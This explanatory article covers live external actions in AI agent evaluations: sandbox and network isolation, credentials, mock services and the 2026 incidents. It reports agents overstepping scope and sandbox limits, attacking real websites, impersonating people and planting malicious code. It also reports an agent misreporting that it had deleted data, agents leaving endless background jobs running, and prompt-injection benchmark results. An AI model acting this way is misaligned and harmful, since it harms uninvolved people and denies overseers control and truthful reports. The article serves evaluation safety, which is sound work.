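# Live external actions in AI agent evaluations: containment, credentials and real consequences

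## How agent evaluations act on the outside world

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, running code or browsing. In an agent evaluation, software records the agent's steps and scores the result. Developers run these evaluations to learn what a model can do and how it behaves before they release it, and government institutes and private testing firms also run them. Many of these tests run entirely on computers that the testers control. In others, the agent sends email through a real mail provider, changes a real cloud account or browses the open internet, and its actions can reach companies and people who have no part in the test. A live action is any action in a test that changes or queries a system outside the test.

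Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including prompts, reasoning, tool calls and their outputs. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. The transcript and the outcome can differ. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. With live actions, part of the outcome is in other people's systems, which the grader usually cannot inspect.

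Older tests of language models needed only a question and an answer key. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the input to an agent's test also includes the tool interfaces and the starting state of the environment. The test's designers therefore decide whether a tool connects to a real service before the agent produces any output.

### One tool call, from text to service and back

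A model's output has no effect until other software, called the harness, acts on it. The harness gives the agent its task and tools, carries out its tool calls, records them and scores the result. Some engineers distinguish an evaluation harness, which runs and scores the test, from an agent harness, which lets the model act, but "harness" alone covers both. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop, in which the harness parses the model's output, executes the selected tool and appends the result to the next request it sends to the model.

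To send an email, the model writes a short structured passage that names a mail tool and gives the recipient, subject and body. The harness recognises the passage as a tool call and runs the tool's function. The function builds a request to the mail service and adds a credential, which is a password, key or token that makes a service accept a request as coming from a particular account. The mail service checks the credential, queues the message for delivery and returns a confirmation. The harness copies the confirmation into the transcript and the model's next prompt, and the model continues.

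The designers could connect the same tool to a mock service, which runs locally, answers like a real service and records requests without passing them on. The model could write the same text and get the same confirmation, but nobody would receive an email. In similar security tests by Fu and colleagues, agents could reach a local server that simulated the attacker, received synthetic stolen data and served harmless imitations of malware. The team could therefore observe harmful effects without contacting any external system.

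The same team insists on distinguishing between attempting a risky action, executing it and causing harm. In their example, an agent runs malicious code that tries to download malware, but no harm follows because the machine lacks the program needed for the download. Live connections matter because they remove one of the barriers that can stop an attempt from harming someone else.

### Isolation from the host and isolation from the network

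Code that the agent writes normally runs in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that isolates it from the host computer. The harness usually stays outside the sandbox. In Inspect, the open-source testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the harness sends commands into the sandbox from outside, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

A sandbox can be open to the outside world, although the word suggests a closed box. UK AISI's protocol classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use, and whether it can execute code), host (whether it can escape to the machine underneath or compromise it) and network (how it can interact with external systems, including the internet). A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another. A script that runs directly on a laptop with its network switched off could wipe the laptop but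 could not send an email. A virtual machine with an unrestricted internet connection protects the tester's computer well but does not protect other people's computers. Engineers use the term "egress" for any path by which data or requests leave the sandbox, so this virtual machine has strong host isolation and unlimited egress.

UK AISI's documentation page *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect executes tool calls in the main process that runs the evaluation, and that this process sends work such as shell commands into a sandbox. If a mail tool contacts the mail provider directly from the main process, its messages never pass through the sandbox, so cutting the sandbox off from the network would not stop them.

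### Three ways out

An agent acts on the outside world most directly through a tool that the designers have connected to a real service. The list of tools limits the kinds of action the agent can take this way. For example, it cannot delete a database with a tool that only sends email. But the list does not limit the arguments the agent passes to a tool, so the agent can email any address unless the harness checks the recipient.

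A working credential inside the sandbox loosens that limit. Designers leave credentials in configuration files and setup scripts, deliberately or by mistake. An agent that reads one can write its own code to call the service and do whatever the account's permissions allow. A key issued for uploading one file may also let the agent delete all the others. To use a credential, the agent also needs a network path to a service that accepts it.

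An open network supplies that path, and it also lets the agent's code load public pages, submit forms and probe servers anywhere without a credential. Testers sometimes open the network deliberately and sometimes by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports a case of each. A misconfigured third-party environment let Anthropic's models onto the internet, while UK AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in the test where that model took unauthorized actions online.

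In practice, these openings combine. An agent with a mail tool can find a password, because people send passwords by email, and an open network lets the agent use it. Closing one opening often leaves another route to the same action. If the designers replace the mail tool with a mock service but leave a cloud key and an open network, the agent may still be able to send real mail through the cloud account. An agent can also create an opening where the designers left none. According to Anthropic's summary, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 through a previously unknown flaw.

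Whether an action was allowed depends on the test's scope, meaning the systems, people and methods that the agent may touch or use. Emailing a mailbox that the testers own and emailing a stranger are both live actions, and a mail provider delivers both emails in the same way, but only the email to the testers' mailbox is within scope.

### An invented example: the office-assistant test

In an invented example, a team tests whether an agent can handle routine office work. The agent must read an inbox, find the latest invoice from a supplier, store it in a cloud bucket (a folder in rented online storage) and email the supplier to confirm receipt. The team has filled the inbox, an account at a real mail service, with its own messages. The supplier is fictitious, and its address belongs to a second mailbox that the team controls. The agent works in a sandbox, a virtual machine with unrestricted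 network access. The script that sets up the sandbox before each run contains a key to the team's cloud account in plain text. The grader checks that the invoice is in the bucket and that the mail service has reported a message as sent.

In a normal run, the agent lists the messages through the mail tool and opens the one with the invoice. It downloads a PDF reader from a public repository, checks the invoice number, takes the key from the setup script and uploads the file. Then it replies to the address the invoice came from. The confirmation arrives in the team's second mailbox and the grader passes the run. The agent has stayed within scope while reading a real mailbox, downloading real software, changing a real cloud account and sending a real email.

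In another run that begins the same way, the agent acts on a line in the invoice that asks customers to write to the supplier's accounts department but gives no address. The agent searches the web for the supplier's name, finds a real company with almost the same name and picks out a clerk's address there. It writes to thank her for the invoice and includes a link to the copy in the bucket, which it has made readable to anyone with the link. The mail service accepts the message. The grader passes the run because it finds a file in the bucket and a message marked as sent.

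The clerk now has a payment document from a company she has never heard of, and nobody on the team knows. Host isolation held throughout but did not prevent this, because the agent did not need to attack anything or escape from its sandbox. It got the address over the open network, sent the message with the mail tool and used the cloud key to share the file. A mock mail service would have recorded the wrong address without delivering the message, but the agent would still have exposed the file in the bucket.

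Testers run many trials because agents behave differently from one to the next, and this repetition makes such a mistake more likely than it appears from a single run. Anthropic's guide describes pass@k, the likelihood of at least one success in *k* attempts, and the same reasoning applies to errors. If the agent writes to the wrong person with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one stray email in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An error rate of 1%, which a team looking only at the average score would hardly notice, gives a probability of about 63% over a hundred runs.

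An incident quite close to the invented case has happened. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test that involved randomly selected websites, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. According to the police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and notified the department on 7 October. The police also said that a filter flagged the tip as spam before it reached investigators, so a safeguard on the recipient's side prevented a further consequence.

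### Why designers choose such set-ups

Evaluators use live services partly for convenience, since a real mail service already exists, while somebody has to write and maintain a mock one. Realism is a better reason. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability come from changing the environment around the model rather than the model itself. This suggests that a test with poor tools will measure a weaker agent than the one customers will use. Testing some abilities also requires live material. In BrowseComp, a benchmark mentioned in Anthropic's guide, agents search the open web for obscure facts. Agents also need to download programs to do their work. UK AISI says that testers find it hard to predict which tools a model will need, and it built its own toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes ran Python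 code securely but gave the agent no internet access. If a designer blocks all downloads, an agent may fail a task because it lacks a program, and the test may wrongly record that it lacks the ability.

### July to September 2026

These risks became a public issue on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. Two days later, Reuters (2026) reported that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation and that lawmakers had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties proposed a separate bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

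Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents involving the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January, about half a year before OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic also paused evaluations and, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, deployed a classifier that blocks a tool call when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access.

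The dispute reached court on 29 September, when the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for an injunction against unauthorized access to third-party systems but sought no damages, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, told the senators that agents can now complete tasks that take human experts days, and that their speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. In October agents in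 another third-party evaluation probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, though Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* records no access to private data.

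## What mock services can and cannot show

Designers who want to keep an agent's actions from reaching strangers can use several set-ups between a mock service and a real one. These set-ups differ in what answers the agent's requests and what still leaves the test.

| Set-up | What answers the agent | What can reach outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses | Saved pages or replies, the same in every run | Nothing |
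| Mock service | A local program that imitates the service | Nothing |
| Self-hosted replica | Working software on the testers' own machines | Nothing |
| Provider's test mode | The provider's own software, which simulates the final effect | Requests to that provider |
| Live reading only | Real websites | Searches and page requests |
| Live use with the final submission blocked | Real websites, up to the last step | All traffic except the blocked request |
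| Fully live | Real services | Everything the agent sends |

Where the table says "nothing", it assumes that the agent has no other route to the network.

### From recorded news to real shops

Recorded responses suit tasks in which the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replay real news articles day by day and ask agents to forecast 330 events from the first three months of 2026, of which the best agent got 25% right. A forecast doesn't change the news, so an archive works as well as the live web, and it also prevents the agent from looking up the answers. Recordings are much less useful when the agent writes to people or changes accounts, because they contain no replies to messages that nobody sent at the time.

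A mock service computes its reply when a request arrives, so it can handle requests its designers did not foresee, within the limits of its program. A self-hosted replica is more faithful because the testers install complete, working software. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks on five websites that the testers host themselves.

Some providers run a test mode on their own systems. For example, a payment company may accept a special card number and return an ordinary receipt without moving any money. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten benchmarks for web agents and lists none that relies on such a mode. Several of the ten send agents to real websites only to look things up, including Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 such tasks on 136 sites. Its tasks require only reading, but an agent with an ordinary browser could still submit a form unless something stopped it.

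ClawBench lets agents work on real websites up to the last step. Its 153 tasks include purchases, bookings and job applications on 144 platforms. For each task, a person first completes the procedure and identifies the request that would commit it, such as the one that places an order. When the agent's browser sends a matching request, ClawBench saves the contents and blocks the request before it reaches the website. A language model then compares the agent's run with the person's to judge whether the agent entered the right details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of tasks, the most among eight models from early 2026, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. The judging model agreed with human judges on 93% of Sonnet's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's.

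The block covers one request per task. Page loads, logins and form-filling before that request reach the real site, so Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with earlier irreversible steps. In a check on all 153 tasks, the software stopped the right request every time and never stopped ordinary navigation. But people did those runs, following the route the annotators had marked. An agent that wrote to the shop through its contact form instead of placing the order would not trigger the block.

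Few benchmarks use fully live tests. Goel and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. They consider such deployments the most realistic option, but also slow, expensive, possibly unsafe and impossible to repeat exactly with another model.

### How a good mock works

An agent's account of its actions is weak evidence, so a good mock keeps a separate record. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from three places: the harness's trace of the run, each service's log of the requests it receives, and a snapshot of the environment afterwards. The collectors work outside the agent's view, and the grading materials stay out of the sandbox until the agent has finished. If an agent reports sending one email but the mail service logged three, the grader can use the log.

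Claw-Eval has 300 tasks, of which 161 involve practical work with one or more services. The others involve images, video and documents or a conversation with a simulated client. Each attempt receives a score of

score = *s*(safety) × (α · *s*(completion) + β · *s*(robustness)), with α + β = 1.

The designers also declared 125 forbidden actions across 86 tasks. If the agent takes one of them, *s*(safety) and the whole score fall to zero, however well the agent did the work. To measure robustness, the designers inject errors and calculate the share of affected tools from which the agent later gets a successful response.

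Ye and colleagues tested 14 models and also had a plain language-model judge do the grading. The judge missed 44% of the safety violations and 13% of the robustness failures that the full procedure found. Strictly, the 44% measures disagreement with the full procedure, but deciding whether a service received a forbidden request takes little judgment. With injected errors, the share of tasks that a model passed at least once in three attempts stayed fairly stable, but the share that it passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. A team using a real mail provider could hardly have run this experiment, because it could not make the provider fail on schedule.

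*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan et al., 2026) uses mock services to study attacks on agents. Each of its 128 cases pairs an ordinary request from the agent's owner with a malicious instruction in something the agent reads during the task, such as a web page, an email or a set-up guide. The agent can send messages, make payments, install extensions and deploy software, but these actions reach only mock services. The network is off, and no case contains a real credential or account. Before every run, the software resets the files, the agent's stored memory and the mocks to the same starting state, so memory corrupted in one run cannot affect the next.

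The team ran every case three times with each of 14 combinations of model and harness. Depending on the combination, the attack succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, and the agents completed the owner's task in 75.0% to 97.6%. Attack success on the same model, GLM-5.2, varied widely by harness, from 12.6% of runs in Nanobot to 23.8% in Hermes and 54.7% in OpenClaw. In OpenClaw, the model named a concrete security risk in 92.2% of runs, so in at least 46.9% of runs it named a risk and the attack still succeeded.

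Even with the safest combination, the attacker succeeded in about 48 of 384 runs. On live services, these would have been real leaks, unauthorised changes or similar harms. Questions of this kind need mock services because nobody could responsibly collect the same figures from real accounts.

### What a closed test leaves out

Many mock services are too simple to reproduce realistic chains of tool calls, changes of state and authentic data formats, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *AgentCanary*. Agents do harm by altering files, making payments and sending messages, so a test in which these effects never occur can miss an attack that needs several steps. Their framework gives agents real tools but fills the inboxes, web pages and financial accounts with invented content, and each change persists through later steps. This addresses the shortcomings of simple mocks without connecting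 anything to a third party's system.

Other people are harder to simulate. In the office-assistant example, the clerk might ignore the stray email, report it as fraud or reply with an order that sends the agent further astray. A mock returns only what its designers wrote or what another model makes up. Claw-Eval uses Claude Opus 4.6 to play the client in its dialogue tasks. When Ye and colleagues had models from two other companies play the client instead, Opus 4.6 still ranked first as the agent among the three models retested. The ranking therefore does not seem to depend on which model plays the client, but this does not show that human clients would behave the same way.

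Real services also behave in ways that a mock service's designers did not program. The errors Claw-Eval injects are transport faults, so its designers have to write stale data or contradictory answers into individual tasks. On the real sites ClawBench uses, anti-bot systems frequently stopped the agents, partly because the agents did not type or move the mouse like people.

HarnessRisk records whether a malicious instruction ends up in the agent's memory, settings or extensions, which happened in 4.0% to 23.9% of runs, depending on the combination. Resetting between runs is good experimental practice, but it erases these changes, so the test cannot follow what a leaked key or a changed policy would cause weeks later.

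A much larger replica has similar gaps. In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with security controls modelled on real ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But the network had no human defenders, real users or cloud identity provider, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and most organisations now rely on cloud services. The testers had also turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly in their virtual machines, and a misconfigured router gave the models access to more internal systems than intended. The results are good evidence that the models can work through a long and unfamiliar intrusion, but much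 weaker evidence that they could do so unnoticed in a company with a capable security team. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against drawing that second conclusion.

Mocks may also simply look artificial to the agent, which can change its behaviour.

### Comparing simulated with live tools

Few experiments isolate the effect of a live connection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average score of 81.4% on Claw-Eval, which uses local services, and a success rate of 33.3% on ClawBench, which uses real websites. The benchmarks also have different tasks and harnesses, and only Claw-Eval gives partial credit, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the live web.

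Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, came closer to a proper comparison. They moved seven existing benchmarks into a common harness and tested 15 models in more than 400,000 runs. For tasks that depend on web searches, they ran the same agents online and then offline, with saved copies in place of the live pages. Results changed substantially depending on what evidence the agent could reach and what form it came in. Zhu and colleagues caution that the comparison does not separate these causes. The saved copies may lack a page the agent would have found online, and they may also present the same pages in a cleaner form.

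Their other results suggest that scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop, GPT-4o originally scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0%. In the common harness, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7%. If a change of harness can reverse a ranking, a difference between mock and live test scores is weak evidence about realism unless everything else stays the same.

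### The argument for live access

Irregular, whose test environment figured in several of the 2026 incidents, has made the most explicit case for giving agents some access to the internet. In Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company writes that controlled access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations", because real attackers use the internet and scenarios without it "lose fidelity". It also says that the field urgently needs to discuss standards for such access, and it has promised a white paper. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

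1. Tests should predict how a model will act in the real world.
2. How it acts there depends on live conditions.
3. No substitute is close enough to those conditions.
4. Testers can hold the risk to outsiders down to an acceptable level.

Companies and governments use test results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, so a test that predicts nothing has little value to them. But many useful tests do not try to predict how a model will behave. HarnessRisk compares combinations of model and harness under equal conditions, and capability tests measure what a model can do at its best. UK AISI's live test in July 2026 was a capability test. According to OpenAI, the institute switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous security work, to measure the model's underlying capability. Whether or not the network is real, a test without these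 filters provides little evidence of how the released product would behave, though it provides more evidence of what an attacker who got round the filters could do.

The anti-bot systems on ClawBench's sites and the online and offline runs in UniACE support the view that live conditions matter. UK AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools and to work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. But "live conditions" covers many different things, and a given test may need only one of them. For example, an agent that needs a program from a public repository does not need to be able to send messages to strangers.

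Irregular's own evaluation seems to have been workable without internet access. It asked the model to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company, and the prompt gave the company's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside that network, but in a handful they attacked a real domain that happened to share the company's name. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports both Irregular's statement that it made internet access available unintentionally and the claim that such access is necessary. These statements are compatible, but the benefits of planned access do not justify unplanned access.

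In September 2026, UK AISI tested whether it could use a substitute, with no internet connection, to study behaviour it had seen in its July evaluation. In that evaluation, it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks with a real internet connection. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They created false identities on GitHub and deceived maintainers of open-source projects there.

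*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the agent's network and target were simulated. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote the output of every tool call, including the replies of imaginary software maintainers. When the agent pointed out a mistake in the simulation, the simulating model could go back and produce a better answer. The agent believed, or had reason to believe, that it was taking part in a capture-the-flag test, in which it must break into a designated target and retrieve a hidden string. The prompt listed the parts of the network that were in scope. Each run in the main experiment began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident.

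The team tested whether the agent would attempt a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that the target uses. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and the team ran each five times, with up to 200 turns per run. GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage, delivering malicious code to an outside project, in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though the team tested it on fewer scenarios. Many runs used up their budget while the agent was still trying to set up a false identity, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

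The simulation also let the team change one thing at a time and repeat each variation dozens of times, which would not have been possible with real maintainers. In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often misbehaved in early testing, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the team added one sentence to the prompt, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. The harness's standard automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs.

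This is strong evidence against the claim that no substitute is close enough. The institute reproduced the kind of conduct it had seen on the live internet, compared three models and found a partial remedy, all without putting outsiders at risk. However, the rates from the two tests are not directly comparable because the tests used different models and tasks. Souly and colleagues name simulation awareness as their main limitation. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real and sometimes justified going ahead on the grounds that they were not. It also claimed to have found errors that did not exist, once because it miscounted the characters in a file's fingerprint. If suspicion of a simulation encouraged the attacks, the rates overstate what Astra would do on a network it believed was real. Yet Irregular's models attacked a real company while believing they were in a simulation,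 so conduct under that belief can matter outside the laboratory too.

The choice of scenario limits the result at least as much. OpenAI ran its own simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In UK AISI's simulation, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's tasks came from work inside the company, while UK AISI's put the agent under pressure in a security exercise after a string of failures. UK AISI knew to build those scenarios because agents had already attacked real projects. The institute concedes in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) that a full assessment also requires "spotting novel failures that have not occurred in prior models". Simulations can measure known failures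 well, but live tests may still reveal unknown ones, although in 2026 they did so by accident and harmed other people.

The substitutes also measured capability better than Irregular's argument would suggest. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI ran every Zero Energy test with the internet off. Both Astra models still succeeded, building or repairing their own tools when they had to. The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear, because it failed every time and an offline test cannot show whether outside tools or documentation would have helped.

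Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it typically runs at least thousands of them before a model's release. As with the stray emails, small risks add up. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, 5,000 independent runs would carry a 39% chance of at least one incident. Incidents are also hard to detect because they usually came hundreds of turns into a run, and because the permitted actions in a security test also look like attacks, so ordinary monitoring software flags most of them.

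Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was most surprised that UK AISI had run its July test without any network sandboxing. With the cyber classifiers also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". His criticism applies more to open access than to the controlled access that Irregular defends. Neither incident tested controlled access, because UK AISI had not told the agents how they could and could not use the connection, and Irregular had not meant to provide one. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, but says this may change as models become stronger.

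## Emails, cloud changes and publications that cannot be undone

Most of the incidents of 2026 happened in security tests, in which the testers had asked the agent to attack something. As the office-assistant example showed, an agent can also affect strangers while doing ordinary work. An external effect is a change outside the test that remains after the agent has acted, such as a message in somebody's inbox or a file missing from a cloud account. Four questions help to judge how serious it is:

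- Can anyone reverse it?
- Whom does it reach?
- Did those people agree to it?
- Who pays for it, whether in money, time or reputation?

The answers differ a good deal between actions that look alike in a transcript.

| Action | Can anyone reverse it? | Whom does it reach? | Did they agree? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Not after delivery | The recipient, and anyone who gets it forwarded | Only if the recipient volunteered | The recipient, in time |
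| Deleting a cloud resource | Only with a backup | The account holder and users of the resource | The account holder perhaps, the users rarely | Whoever relied on it |
| Exposing a cloud file | Access can end, but copies remain | Anyone who finds the link | The people named in the file rarely did | The people named in the file |
| Running up a bill | Sometimes, through a refund | The account holder | Usually, up to a budget | The account holder |
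| Opening a code contribution | Closing it leaves a public record | The project's maintainers and followers | It depends on the project's rules | The maintainers, in reviewing time |
| Publishing a package | Withdrawal leaves installed copies | Anyone whose software installs it | They chose a package, not a test | The users and the registry |

Reversing an effect means putting everyone back where they were, which is a stricter standard than stopping further harm. Some mail programs have an undo button, but it works by delaying the message for a few seconds. After delivery, the sender can only send an apology.

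Consent is hardest to judge for code contributions, which are proposed changes to a project's files that a maintainer has to read before accepting or rejecting. Public projects invite such proposals, but the invitation may not extend to agents. Scientific Python, a community that publishes guidance for developers of research software, offers projects a sample policy under which "Autonomous agents may not contribute." The policy also covers comments, security reports and issues, which are public notes to maintainers. It binds only the projects that adopt it, so an agent would have to check each project's rules first.

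A published package can cause trouble without containing any malicious code. If an agent publishes a half-finished library under a plausible name, other developers may build on it, and their software may break when the testers take the library down.

### Thank-you notes from the AI Village

The nonprofit Sage runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies pursue a new goal most weeks. Adam Binksmith, who helps run Sage, describes the setup in *How the AI Village works*. Each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google Workspace account with Gmail, and a GitHub account. The agents share a Cloudflare token for putting websites online, and some have used their Google accounts to join Substack, Twitter and the merchandise service Printful. The organisers rarely intervene, typically sending an opening message and perhaps one to four more in a week with 20 hours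 of running time.

On 22 December 2025, AI Digest asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Several agents began to send thank-you emails to software developers, teachers and craft bloggers who had never heard of the project. AI Digest's own record, *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), gives a total of 157 "acts" by Christmas Day in one place and hundreds of emails in another. These figures are approximate because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the day-by-day account, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

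The agents carefully checked that each email had been sent and, if it had, counted it as a verified act. Nearly all the recipients did not reply. The record includes one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

The best-documented email went to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed its history from the Village's public transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the public record of a code change. Its session ended three times, after it had typed the address, the subject line and the body, and each time it carried on in a new session. About six minutes after finding the address, it pressed "send", checked that the number of messages in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, declared the act complete and began to look for the next recipient.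 The set-up did not require a person to read the message at any point.

Pike responded with a furious public post. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." to the thank-you note he received. The developer Dan Abramov wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the subject. Some angry readers blamed Anthropic because the email to Pike had the name of its model on it, although Anthropic had no part in the experiment.

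There had been a warning sign earlier in the year, when four Claude agents in the Village sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or inventions, and most of the addresses were made up. In November, Sage published an article about the inaccuracies. Willison objects that the article missed the main problem, which was that agents wrote to strangers without human review. The note to Pike supports this objection, because it was polite and praised real achievements but still angered him.

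On 26 December, the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who had not written to them first. The agents then began preparing contributions to open-source projects, and 37 minutes after the first ban the organisers also forbade code contributions and comments on GitHub. Binksmith conceded that the organisers should probably have changed the agents' instructions sooner, when the emails to charities began. Willison at first thought disabling the mail accounts would have been better, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere.

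By June 2026, Sage had a stricter system, in which an agent must submit the recipient and the text for approval before it contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people. The organisers approve a request only if the message should be of substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith says they introduced this check because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it.

Agents do not need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to contact AI agents outside the Village. The second exemption can still create work for people. In March 2026, when the goal was to interact with outside agents, the Village's agents opened more than 20 issues on other projects within half an hour, according to AI Digest. The projects were about AI agents, but human maintainers may still have had to deal with the issues.

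### Resetting the test and repairing the damage

Testers usually reset the sandbox between runs, as in HarnessRisk, but a reset does not affect a mail provider's servers or a recipient's inbox.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, live email accounts and access to a group chat. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail. The paper describes eleven cases, which show that certain failures can happen but don't measure how often they do.

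In one case, a researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, so it proposed resetting its mail set-up, asked for confirmation, carried out the reset and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The reset had removed only the local mail software, so Ash could no longer use its account, and the owner had to reinstall everything by hand.

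Restoring a sandbox does not undo the agent's actions outside it, and can make their effects harder to repair. If the only list of the agent's messages is inside the sandbox, restoring it erases the information the team needs to find the recipients and apologise.

Running costs can also continue after a reset. A researcher in the same experiment told two agents to respond to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The cost was small, but nobody had set an end point, and one agent had scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. In another attempt, Ash started two background programs that would never stop on their own and announced that the set-up was complete. Restoring the virtual machine would have ended all of these jobs, but if an agent had rented a server through a cloud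 account, the server would have kept running and the provider would have kept charging for it.

Public posts are even harder to undo. Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone. But the names were still in its current conversation, and changing its files could not affect what readers of the post had already seen.

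A team that wants to undo an external effect has to work with the people and companies involved. It may need to close a public link, find out from the storage provider who opened the file and notify anyone whose details were in it. Those affected often have to do part of the work themselves. After the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, the affected company revoked and replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

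### A mistaken fraud report

In a second invented example, a team tests whether an agent can summarise company accounts. To make the task realistic, the team uses a real manufacturer's published accounts and adds a made-up ledger of individual sales. The agent must email its summary to the finance director, whose address in the test belongs to a mailbox the team controls. A bug in the program that generated the ledger entered eleven large sales twice.

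The agent notices the duplicates and concludes that the company is inflating its revenue. It looks up the financial regulator's address for tip-offs and sends a report that names the company and its real finance director. Then it finishes and sends the summary. The agent has not broken into anything, and duplicate sales in a genuine ledger would be a reason for concern. A filter that looks for malicious code or stolen passwords would not flag the report.

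The grader checks the figures in the summary and whether the finance director's mailbox received it. The run passes whether it uses a mock mail tool or a real mail provider. If the designers had forbidden any message to an outsider, as Claw-Eval's designers could have done, both versions would score zero. Under either rule, the score is the same whether or not the regulator received the report.

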